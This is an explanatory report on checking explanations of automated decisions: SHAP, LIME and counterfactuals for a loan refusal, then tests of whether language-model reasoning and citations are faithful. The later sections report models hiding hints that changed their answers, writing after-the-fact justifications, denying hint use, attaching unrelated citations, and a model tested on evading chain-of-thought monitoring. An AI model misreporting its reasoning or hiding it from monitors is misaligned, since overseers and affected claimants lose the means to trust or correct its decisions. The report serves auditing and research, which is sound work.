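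Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already switched in, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v(S)* is the number of points they take off the score together. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. For the debt, *S* can be empty (weight 1/3, and adding the debt takes off 30 points), contain only the job (1/6, 30), contain only the missed payment (1/6, 60) or contain both (1/3, 60). The weighted sum is 10 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 45 points.

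Here the formula splits the interaction's 30 points equally between the debt and the missed payment. The equal split is a convention about fairness and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values the basis of SHAP. They considered explanations that give each input a share and add the shares up, and proved that only the Shapley shares meet three conditions:

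- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

This proof shows that the shares are unique once someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. It doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, though people sometimes cite it that way. A scoring model can't usually run with an empty field, so the software has to put some value there. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output and fill absent inputs with values from the data, which in effect compares the applicant with many people instead of one.

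The number of runs also grows quickly. Three inputs need eight runs, but twenty need more than a million, so SHAP software usually tests a sample of the combinations or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### LIME's local approximation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one case:

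1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the model's outputs for the copies.

The formula's weights are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee write the fitting step as

*ξ = argmin [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]*

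where *f* is the model, *g* the simple formula and *π* the weight that each copy gets for its closeness. *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the weighted copies, and *Ω* is a penalty that keeps *g* simple.

Suppose the weights in the loan case are so narrow that only copies with one difference removed count. Removing the debt raises the score from 530 to 590, removing the missed payment raises it to 600, and a longer time in the job raises it to 540. The formula that fits these runs subtracts 60 points for the debt, 70 for the missed payment and 10 for the short time in the job. These add up to 140 points, more than the real gap of 110, because the formula counts the interaction twice. It would therefore give the reference applicant 670 instead of 640. LIME's formula isn't meant to be accurate for her, since she differs from the refused applicant in three ways and lies outside the neighbourhood.

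If all eight runs counted equally, the best-fitting formula would assign 45, 55 and 10, the same as the Shapley shares, but it would give the refused applicant a score of 537.5. So the answer depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb and that these weights do not produce Shapley values. They worked out the weights that do, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP.

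LIME makes its copies at random, so it can also give different answers for the same applicant on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The study also sorted numbers such as age into bands and examined how the explanations changed. When the banding changed the model's output, SHAP's share for age tended to change with it, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's formula includes a constant, which may absorb a general rise or fall in the output. LIME may also fit badly because it draws a straight line through a function that moves in steps, or its random variation may hide a real effect. The study could not separate these possible reasons, but two of them would mean that LIME only looks stable under banding.

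### The smallest change that would get the loan

An applicant may care less about how to divide 110 points than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling applicants this directly. In its example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. As with a rerun test, the lender doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculation.

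Many changes would reverse a refusal, and the paper's ideal is the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual case. For the loan, this means finding the altered file *x′* that

*minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 600*

where *x* is the applicant's real file, *f* is the model and *d* measures the size of the change.

The smallest change that would get the applicant the loan, measured by the number of inputs changed, is removing the missed payment. The table of eight runs shows that she would then score 600, and that no other single change is enough. This tells her what she needs to know if the missed payment is a mistake in her file, because correcting it would reverse the decision. If she did miss the payment, she can't undo it.

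Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals from "actionable recourse", a change the person can make. His example is someone who can't become younger but could cancel some credit cards. The refused applicant's only actionable option is to bring her debt down to the reference level and stay in her job longer. Together these changes also give 600. Neither change is enough alone, since lower debt gives 590 and longer employment gives 540.

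There is no natural way to decide whether €5,000 less debt is a smaller change than two more years in a job. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by which facts the person can change. A lender that reports only the nearest counterfactual could leave the applicant believing that nothing she does will help.

A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same, which may not be true in practice. To pay off her debt, the applicant might spend savings that the model also scores, or take a second job that resets her length of employment. By the time she has paid it off, the lender may have a new model or a higher cut-off. Paying off the debt would bring her score to exactly 600, so even a small change elsewhere in her file could lead to another refusal.

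Both routes give 600, but she couldn't have found either from the Shapley shares. If she took the missed payment's share of 55 as the points she would gain without it, she would expect 585 and a refusal. The shares for the debt and the job also add up to 55, so she would again expect 585 from changing those two instead. The Shapley calculation assigns half of the interaction to each of the two interacting inputs, but removing either input removes the whole interaction.

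### A different reference applicant, a different main reason

If the lender instead picks a reference applicant who has also missed a payment and so scores 600, the gap is only 70 points. The missed payment gets no share because both people have one. The debt gets 60 points, which include the interaction, because adding debt to a missed payment triggers it. The job gets 10. Debt is now the main reason for the refusal, although the applicant, the model and the score of 530 are unchanged.

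| Method | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference with no missed payment | 55 | 45 | 10 | 110 |
| Shapley, reference with a missed payment | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| LIME, one difference removed at a time | 70 | 60 | 10 | 140 |

All three rows are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The first shows why she scored lower than someone with a clean record, the second shows why she scored lower than someone who had also missed a payment and still got a loan, and the third shows how the score responds to small changes in her own file. The missed payment is zero in the second row because both people had missed one, so it does not explain the gap between their scores, even though it lowered hers by 70 points.

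Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason. They simulated credit files, trained a model made of many decision trees and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%. They then computed Shapley shares for 400 refused applicants, comparing each with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and repeated the exercise five times. When they used the 50 people most similar to the applicant instead of 50 chosen at random, the main reason changed for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered far less in this simulation, since replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the data changed the main reason for only about 7%.

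Their most detailed example resembles the loan case. The applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. The randomly chosen references also used 53% on average, but only about half had any overdue account, so overdue payments were by far the largest reason for the low score. The similar references all had overdue accounts but used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, the applicant's heavy credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

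They also stress that shares can add up exactly to the gap even when the reference is inappropriate. No calculation can settle whether a reference is appropriate. An applicant who suspects a mistake in her payment history needs a comparison with people who have clean records. An applicant who wants to know what to do next learns more from a comparison with people who share the facts she can't change, but that comparison would hide a missed payment. American credit rules, as described earlier, accept more than one comparison group, so a lender should at least choose one in advance and use it for everyone. Otherwise it could pick whichever group produced the most convenient reason.

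With SHAP, the choice of reference is often made in the software's settings, where it is easy to miss. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley calculation that differ in how they fill in absent inputs. These include using zeros, averages, values drawn from other people's files, and values drawn only from people who resemble this applicant in the inputs already switched in. Drawing each value from anyone's file can produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for such a person may mean very little. Drawing only from similar people avoids this, but then an input that the model ignores can get a share of the score just because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Two reports that cite "SHAP values" may therefore rest on different calculations.

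### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used LIME, SHAP and similar methods, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same output. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal, while another counted it in the applicant's favour. Nearly all the interviewees thought comparing the raw numbers from different methods was pointless. They instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

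The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

*agreement = | top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B) | / k*

In the loan case, the top two inputs with one reference applicant are the missed payment, then the debt. With the other reference applicant, they are the debt, then the job. The two lists share one of their two inputs, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, also requires shared inputs to hold the same position, so it is zero here.

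They applied the measures to six explanation methods and four datasets. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how fast a neural network's output changes as each input changes slightly. On the two tabular datasets, the methods disagreed about as much for a neural network as for logistic regression, or more. They disagreed much more for a network that classified news stories, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of about 0.90, while two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

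Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because a gradient and a Shapley share measure different things. The more worrying result came from an online study in which the team showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Users had no reliable way to tell which explanations were right, and the study could not determine this either.

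*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This lets a designer control how much the methods disagree. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and retraining doesn't help an applicant whom the old model has already scored.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) have since shown, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that part of the problem has no technical fix. They studied methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients,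 a popular method for neural networks.

Their central result is that, if the type of model is flexible enough, an input's share alone isn't enough to work out how the model behaves when that input changes a little. For any share, say +20 for income, and any behaviour near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income, falls with it or stays the same, some model of that type has both. So no rule for reading the shares is guaranteed to beat a coin toss on whether more income would help.

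This is because a complete method has to account for the whole distance between the applicant and the reference data. How the model treats people with very different incomes affects the share, even when it has no bearing on a small change in this applicant's income. A share near zero therefore does not show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

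People who cite the theorem often leave out its limits. It applies to models as flexible as a moderately large neural network, but not to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the shares are usually informative for the models people train in practice. The team tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if small changes to the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data but failed in many other cases, and every method did badly on images.

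Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model until the answer is clear. In one example, they wanted to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% would move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such effects without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. A scoring model that takes a millisecond per run would finish in 20 seconds. This supports using rerun tests for single decisions. But the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs that change together, so the method suits a specific question about a few inputs better than an open search through hundreds.

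### Inputs that carry the same information

Later work found that correlated inputs are another obstacle. A credit file may contain a card balance, a credit limit and the percentage of the limit in use, and any two of these determine the third. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of inputs is correlated, shares for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues requires complicated ones. It also offers a solution, which is to assign shares to whole groups of inputs. These can succeed where single shares fail.

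*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings, with 305 theorems checked in the proof-checking language Lean. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can simultaneously be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete (ordering every input without ties). Suppose the lender trains its model twice on the same data with different random starting points. One version may rely on the card balance and the other on the percentage of the limit in use, with almost identical scores. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the two versions. The paper proposes averaging the shares over many retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated inputs tied.

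Averaging input rankings across retrained models is sensible for a lender that wants to know what predicts default in general. It is unsuitable for explaining one refusal, because only one of those models scored the applicant. If that model relied on her card balance, an average over models that never processed her application would describe reasons the lender did not use. If rankings change when the model is retrained, that is a good reason not to generalise from one model's ranking, but it does not make the ranking wrong about that model.

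Grouping works better for a single decision. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and percentage in use as one block and always replace them together, so the model never scores a file in which the three figures contradict one another. The block gets one share, which the analyst has to calculate using whole blocks, because adding the three fields' separate shares generally gives a different number. But a large share for the block does not show whether the lender should tell the applicant that her balance was too high or her limit too low.

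### Whether the explanations help the people who read them

Banks and payment companies often show attributions to staff who check a model's output. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether this improves reviewers' decisions. Across 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw a model's score with either a chart of Shapley shares or no explanation. None of the eight ways of calculating the shares made participants more accurate, but the explanations did make them more confident, which is a problem when a reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes.

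The usual measures of explanation quality did not predict which charts people found clear. Some also fail at the more basic task of detecting a damaged explanation. Selbæk and Hammer damaged sound explanations by known amounts and checked which measures detected the damage. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged versions above the originals. A third did not detect the shuffling of an explanation's values. A supplier's report that its explanations score well on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

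### Checks a reviewer can run

The owner of a model can also deliberately make its attributions misleading, so a reviewer should test the model itself instead of relying on the owner's charts. This requires the decision record and permission to run the stored version of the model, but not access to its weights. In the loan case, the reviewer could do the following:

1. **Reproduce the score.** If the stored inputs do not give 530, the explanation may describe a different version of the model.
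2. **Add up the shares.** For SHAP, 640 − 55 − 45 − 10 should equal the recorded 530. This catches copying errors but not false reasons, because the total would be the same if someone had swapped the shares for the debt and the job.
3. **Change the reference.** The reviewer should ask whom the lender compared the applicant with and repeat the calculation with another reasonable choice. If the main reason changes, the explanation has to state the comparison.
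4. **Test each reason on the model.** Removing the missed payment gives 600, removing the debt gives 590 and removing both gives 630. The two separate gains are 70 and 60, but the joint gain is only 100, which reveals the interaction. For an input such as income, the reviewer should try a range of values, since the score may rise and then fall.
5. **Move linked fields together.** A test that lowers the card balance but leaves the percentage in use unchanged describes an applicant who can't exist.
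6. **Repeat any method that uses random samples.** If the missed payment's share varies between 48 and 62 across runs and the debt's between 38 and 52, the explanation can't support a claim about which came first.
7. **Try the suggested route on the whole system.** The lender may have a separate rule that refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. An applicant who paid off her debt and stayed in her job would then reach 600 and still not get the loan.

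## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its output

Unlike the lender, the benefit agency has a language model that can write out reasons along with each recommendation. An official could paste these reasons straight into the rejection letter. They usually read well, but they may not describe what led the model to recommend rejection, so the agency needs to test them first.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

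A language model writes reasons the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time. If the prompt asks for a recommendation followed by reasons, the model writes the recommendation, such as "reject", before it writes any of the reasons, so those reasons can't have influenced the recommendation. The model writes them as a plausible continuation of the prompt, the file it was given and the recommendation.

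The agency can instead ask the model to reason before it answers, or use a reasoning model, which developers train to do this at length. This text is called a chain of thought, and it can affect the recommendation because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. If the model adds up three payslips and writes down €1,480, it can compare that total with the income limit.

A model's chain of thought may have no effect on its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt *P* to the answer *A*. In *P → C → A*, the answer depends on the chain of thought, *C*. In *P → A*, the model produces the answer directly from the prompt, without using the chain of thought. The text can look the same in both cases. Examining a model's internals sometimes reveals a different method from the one it described, but most tests of stated reasons need only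 inputs and outputs.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model reaches an answer from the prompt and then writes a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
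- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words do not describe that computation. Researchers delete or alter steps and see whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact wording carries information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse.

Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes results for the full set. Many researchers nonetheless treat a model's stated reasoning as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

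### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Most tests of stated reasons follow an experiment that Miles Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an authority's suggested answer or a pattern in where the right answer appeared in the worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

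In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

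Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relationship to model size.

The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Changed answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
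|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that came from earlier answers or expert opinions, and these are also the hints most likely to appear in a benefit file. For example, the file might show that another official rejected the same person last year.

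The percentages are less precise than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks his blunter hints and broader definition of acknowledgement partly explain the difference. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some answers may also have changed by chance. When Young only reordered the options, 186 of about 6,000 runs switched to the target answer. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row also happened by chance, the model would have acknowledged the hint in about half of the changes the hint caused, instead of 35.5%.

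Young also searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked only for one option, so a short answer could be expected to omit the hint. Either way, an agency that stores only the final reply will lose most acknowledgements of the hint, so it should also keep the chain of thought if its supplier provides it.

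A model's denial is not good evidence that it ignored a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although they had demonstrably used one in their answers.

### When the task requires written reasoning

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examined what happens when the model has to work to understand the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first repeated one of Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, with hard maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so if the model solved one after receiving a hint, it had almost certainly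 used the hint.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser, and the answer was the brainteaser's solution plus four. METR also measured how often each model could work out a clue without a chain of thought. It found only three runs in which the reasoning plausibly hid what the model had done, out of 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning.

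That figure uses a more lenient standard than Anthropic's. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model could pass by doing the clue's arithmetic while saying the numbers came from a dream. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, models often failed, even when the clue was difficult. But another language model, reading the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

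Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports a similar pattern across 11 models. They often followed simple hints without saying so, but when a hint required calculation, they followed it hardly more often than chance. Reasoning can still be less faithful on harder tasks in other ways. On one set of logic problems, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) classed 18.18% of the chains of thought on easy problems as unfaithful and 38.25% on hard ones. It attributes the failures on hard problems to skipped steps and contradictions, which METR was not looking for.

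For the benefit claim, this suggests that the chain of thought is fairly good evidence of how the model added up the claimant's income. It is much weaker evidence that her foreign-sounding name or an official's unkind remark had no effect on the model's output, because either can influence a model without any written reasoning.

Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Davies and Bearman quote its documentation as saying that the range of tasks the model can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often its reasons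 for an ordinary recommendation are wrong. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible, while Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, though less of it in more powerful models.

### Whether the reasons predict other decisions

Hint tests reveal less as models get better at ignoring hints. A model that never follows the professor's suggestion passes the test without showing that its other reasons are true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's reasons help someone predict its answers to similar cases. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient.

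They gave 18 models descriptions of real cases, such as patients and employees, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other language models then predicted the answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

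If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 14%, so the gain is 6/20, or 30%. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. These gains are the best evidence that stated reasons contain real information.

Two further results limit how much an agency can rely on it. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation that a different model had written for the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from sensible reasoning that another model could have supplied, rather than from anything specific to the model that made the decision. The explanation also led all the predicting models to the wrong answer in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving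 to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

Reversing a question can expose a similar inconsistency without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two logically opposite questions, with a plausible argument each time. The agency could ask the model whether to reject the claim and, separately, whether to accept it. If the model argues for "yes" both times, neither set of reasons is very trustworthy.

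Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much closer to those of the lender and the agency. They gave language models pairs of loan, job or university applications that differed in one characteristic, and looked for characteristics that changed decisions but that the models rarely cited. In 2,500 invented loan applications, a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve the loan 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one application but decided that good credit outweighed the debt in the other.

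Neither explanation in that pair looks suspicious on its own. An official who read the refusal would see a reasonable concern about debt, and would have to change the sentence and run the model again to discover the effect of religion.

### Citations that support a claim without having produced it

The agency's model might cite a document for each statement, such as section 4 of the guidance for the income limit of €1,400. An official can check whether section 4 contains that limit. If it does, the citation is correct, but the model may have taken the figure from somewhere else. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree.

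*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a faithful citation as one where the answer causally depends on the cited document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to use, as the agency's software does.) The difference matters if the guidance changes. A model that reads section 4 will apply the new limit, while one that relies on memory may keep using the old limit and cite the new document for it.

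Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to an irrelevant document. They asked a model a question with five passages to draw on, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

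Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The test more directly measures how often four copied words can redirect a citation, which isn't quite the same as how many of the original citations were false. The model was fairly small, so the rates for larger ones may differ. Three versions of it that other teams had trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better.

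Their study also shows why a test needs an unedited comparison. In one variant, the researchers added the words to a passage they had chosen because the model had already cited it for another sentence. The model had therefore cited the passage in 100% of the original answers, and it did so in 79% to 90% of the new ones. Without the original figure, the new one would look like a huge effect of the added words.

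To test the citation of section 4, the agency can remove that section from the prompt and run the model again. There are two main possible results:

- The model no longer states the limit, or writes that it cannot find one. This is good evidence that the figure came from section 4.
- The model still states €1,400. It may have remembered the figure or found it in another document, so the agency should look for the limit elsewhere in the prompt.

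Even in the second case, the model may have used section 4 for its original answer and turned to another source only once the section was gone. The agency can get clearer evidence by changing the limit to €1,550 in a test copy. If the model now applies €1,550 to the claimant's income of €1,480, it is using the document. If it still applies €1,400 and cites section 4, the citation is unfaithful. Because the output can vary between runs, the agency should run each version more than once.

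### A rerun test on the benefit claim

Suppose the benefit claim depends on whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Her file contains an old note in which a caseworker calls her "difficult". The note is irrelevant under the rules, and the model's reasons for recommending rejection do not mention it. The claimant suspects it counted against her anyway.

If the system always returned the same output for the same input, one run with the note and one without it would be enough. But both the recommendation and the reasons can vary from run to run, so, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, nobody should treat a single run as definitive evidence. The agency has to compare how often the model recommends rejection with and without the note:

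1. It takes the stored prompt, documents and database answers, and uses the same version of the model with the same settings.
2. It makes a second version of the prompt that differs only in the missing note. It keeps the request for reasons in both, because asking for an explanation can itself change a model's answers.
3. It decides how many runs to do and what counts as a recommendation to reject before it sees any results.
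4. It runs the two versions alternately, so that a change in the service during the day affects both equally.
5. It counts the rejections and the explanations that mention the note.

The results below are invented.

| Version of the file | Runs | Recommended rejection | Reasons mention the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 200 | 124 (62%) | 6 (3%) |
| Without the note | 200 | 96 (48%) | Not applicable |

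The difference is 62 − 48 = 14 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since another 400 runs would give slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the difference tends to vary for this reason. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two rejection rates and *n₁* and *n₂* as the numbers of runs, it is

*SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]*

*= √[ (0.62 × 0.38)/200 + (0.48 × 0.52)/200 ] ≈ 0.049*

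The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

*0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.049 ≈ 0.04 to 0.24*

So the note plausibly raises the rejection rate by 4 to 24 points. The interval excludes zero, which is fairly strong evidence that the note has some effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With the same percentages but only 50 runs of each version, the interval would have been about −5 to 33 points, and the agency could not have ruled out chance.

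The version with the note produced 28 more rejections than the version without it, but only six of its 200 explanations mention the note. The stated reasons would have given a reader almost no warning of the note's effect, and reading more of them would not have helped much.

The agency also has to account for how many details it tests, because each test can produce a false alarm. If it tests 20 details that have no effect, it should expect about one of the 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of characteristics they test. For 20 details, the usual 5% becomes 0.25% for each. The agency avoids most of this problem if the claimant names one suspect detail in advance.

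### Why the test does not settle the logged recommendation

The 400 runs show what the system tends to do with this file, but not whether the note caused the one recommendation the official received, because the model also recommends rejection in 48% of runs without the note.

Suppose the note can only push the model towards rejection. The model recommends rejection in 62 of every 100 runs with the note. In 48 of those, it would have recommended rejection even without the note, and the other 14 depended on the note. The chance that the logged rejection depended on the note is therefore 14/62, or about 23%.

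The note might also steer some runs away from rejection, for example by leading the model to consider whether the caseworker had treated the claimant unfairly. More of the rejections could then depend on the note, because these runs would offset some of the rejections it caused. Since 52% of the runs without the note do not recommend rejection, as many as 52 of the 62 rejections (84%) could depend on it. The results therefore fit any figure from 23% to 84%, even before allowing for chance variation in the counts.

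Knowing the random numbers behind the original output would not solve this. Removing the note slightly changes the probability of every later word, so the same random number may pick a different word for reasons unrelated to the claimant. The logged reasons also do not show whether the note mattered, since they would probably omit it either way.

The test still gives the agency a good reason to act, because a note that should have no weight probably makes rejection more likely, and the official relied on a recommendation from a model that had the note in its input. The agency can have another official decide the claim again without the note or the recommendation. It should also find out whether other files contain similar remarks. The 400 runs measure the effect for only one claimant. To measure it across its claims, the agency can run many different files once with the remark and once without,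 as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loans, and compare how many recommendations change in each direction.

### Deriving the decision from formal rules

Another approach is to have a separate program make the recommendation instead of the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Language models translate the text into formal conditions, and a separate program derives the decision from them. The reasons given are the steps of that derivation, so they cannot differ from what produced the decision. This is a more formal version of the split suggested earlier, in which a language model extracts the facts and published rules are applied to them to reach a decision.

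Applied to the earlier claim about income, it would work like this:

1. A language model turns the rules into conditions. Income must be at most €1,400 a month, or at most €1,700 for someone with a long-term illness.
2. A language model looks for each fact in the file and marks it as observed, filled in under a written policy, or unresolved. It finds an income of €1,480. It finds no long-term illness, because the software cut the last page of the doctor's letter, so the agency's policy fills in "no illness".
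3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, finds that the claim fails.
4. The solver searches for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the result. One change is enough here, and the solver might return a long-term illness.
5. A language model puts the result into ordinary prose.

The rejection would still be wrong, but the claimant could see from the explanation that the agency had assumed she had no long-term illness. She could correct this by sending in the missing page. Step 4 is less dependable because the solver returns only one smallest set of changes, even if others are equally small. She might learn that a lower income would have been enough and see no mention of illness.

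Researchers tested whether the reasons that ordinary language-model systems give for a refusal determine it. They edited each patient's record to remove the stated obstacles and ran the system again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. Even with the best system, more than a third of patients would still have been refused after meeting the stated conditions. A clinician who checked a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so invalid edits probably caused some of the failures. In VERDICT, removing the stated obstacles always reverses the decision, but this guarantee covers only the formal conditions. A language model that has to reread the edited record can still misread it.

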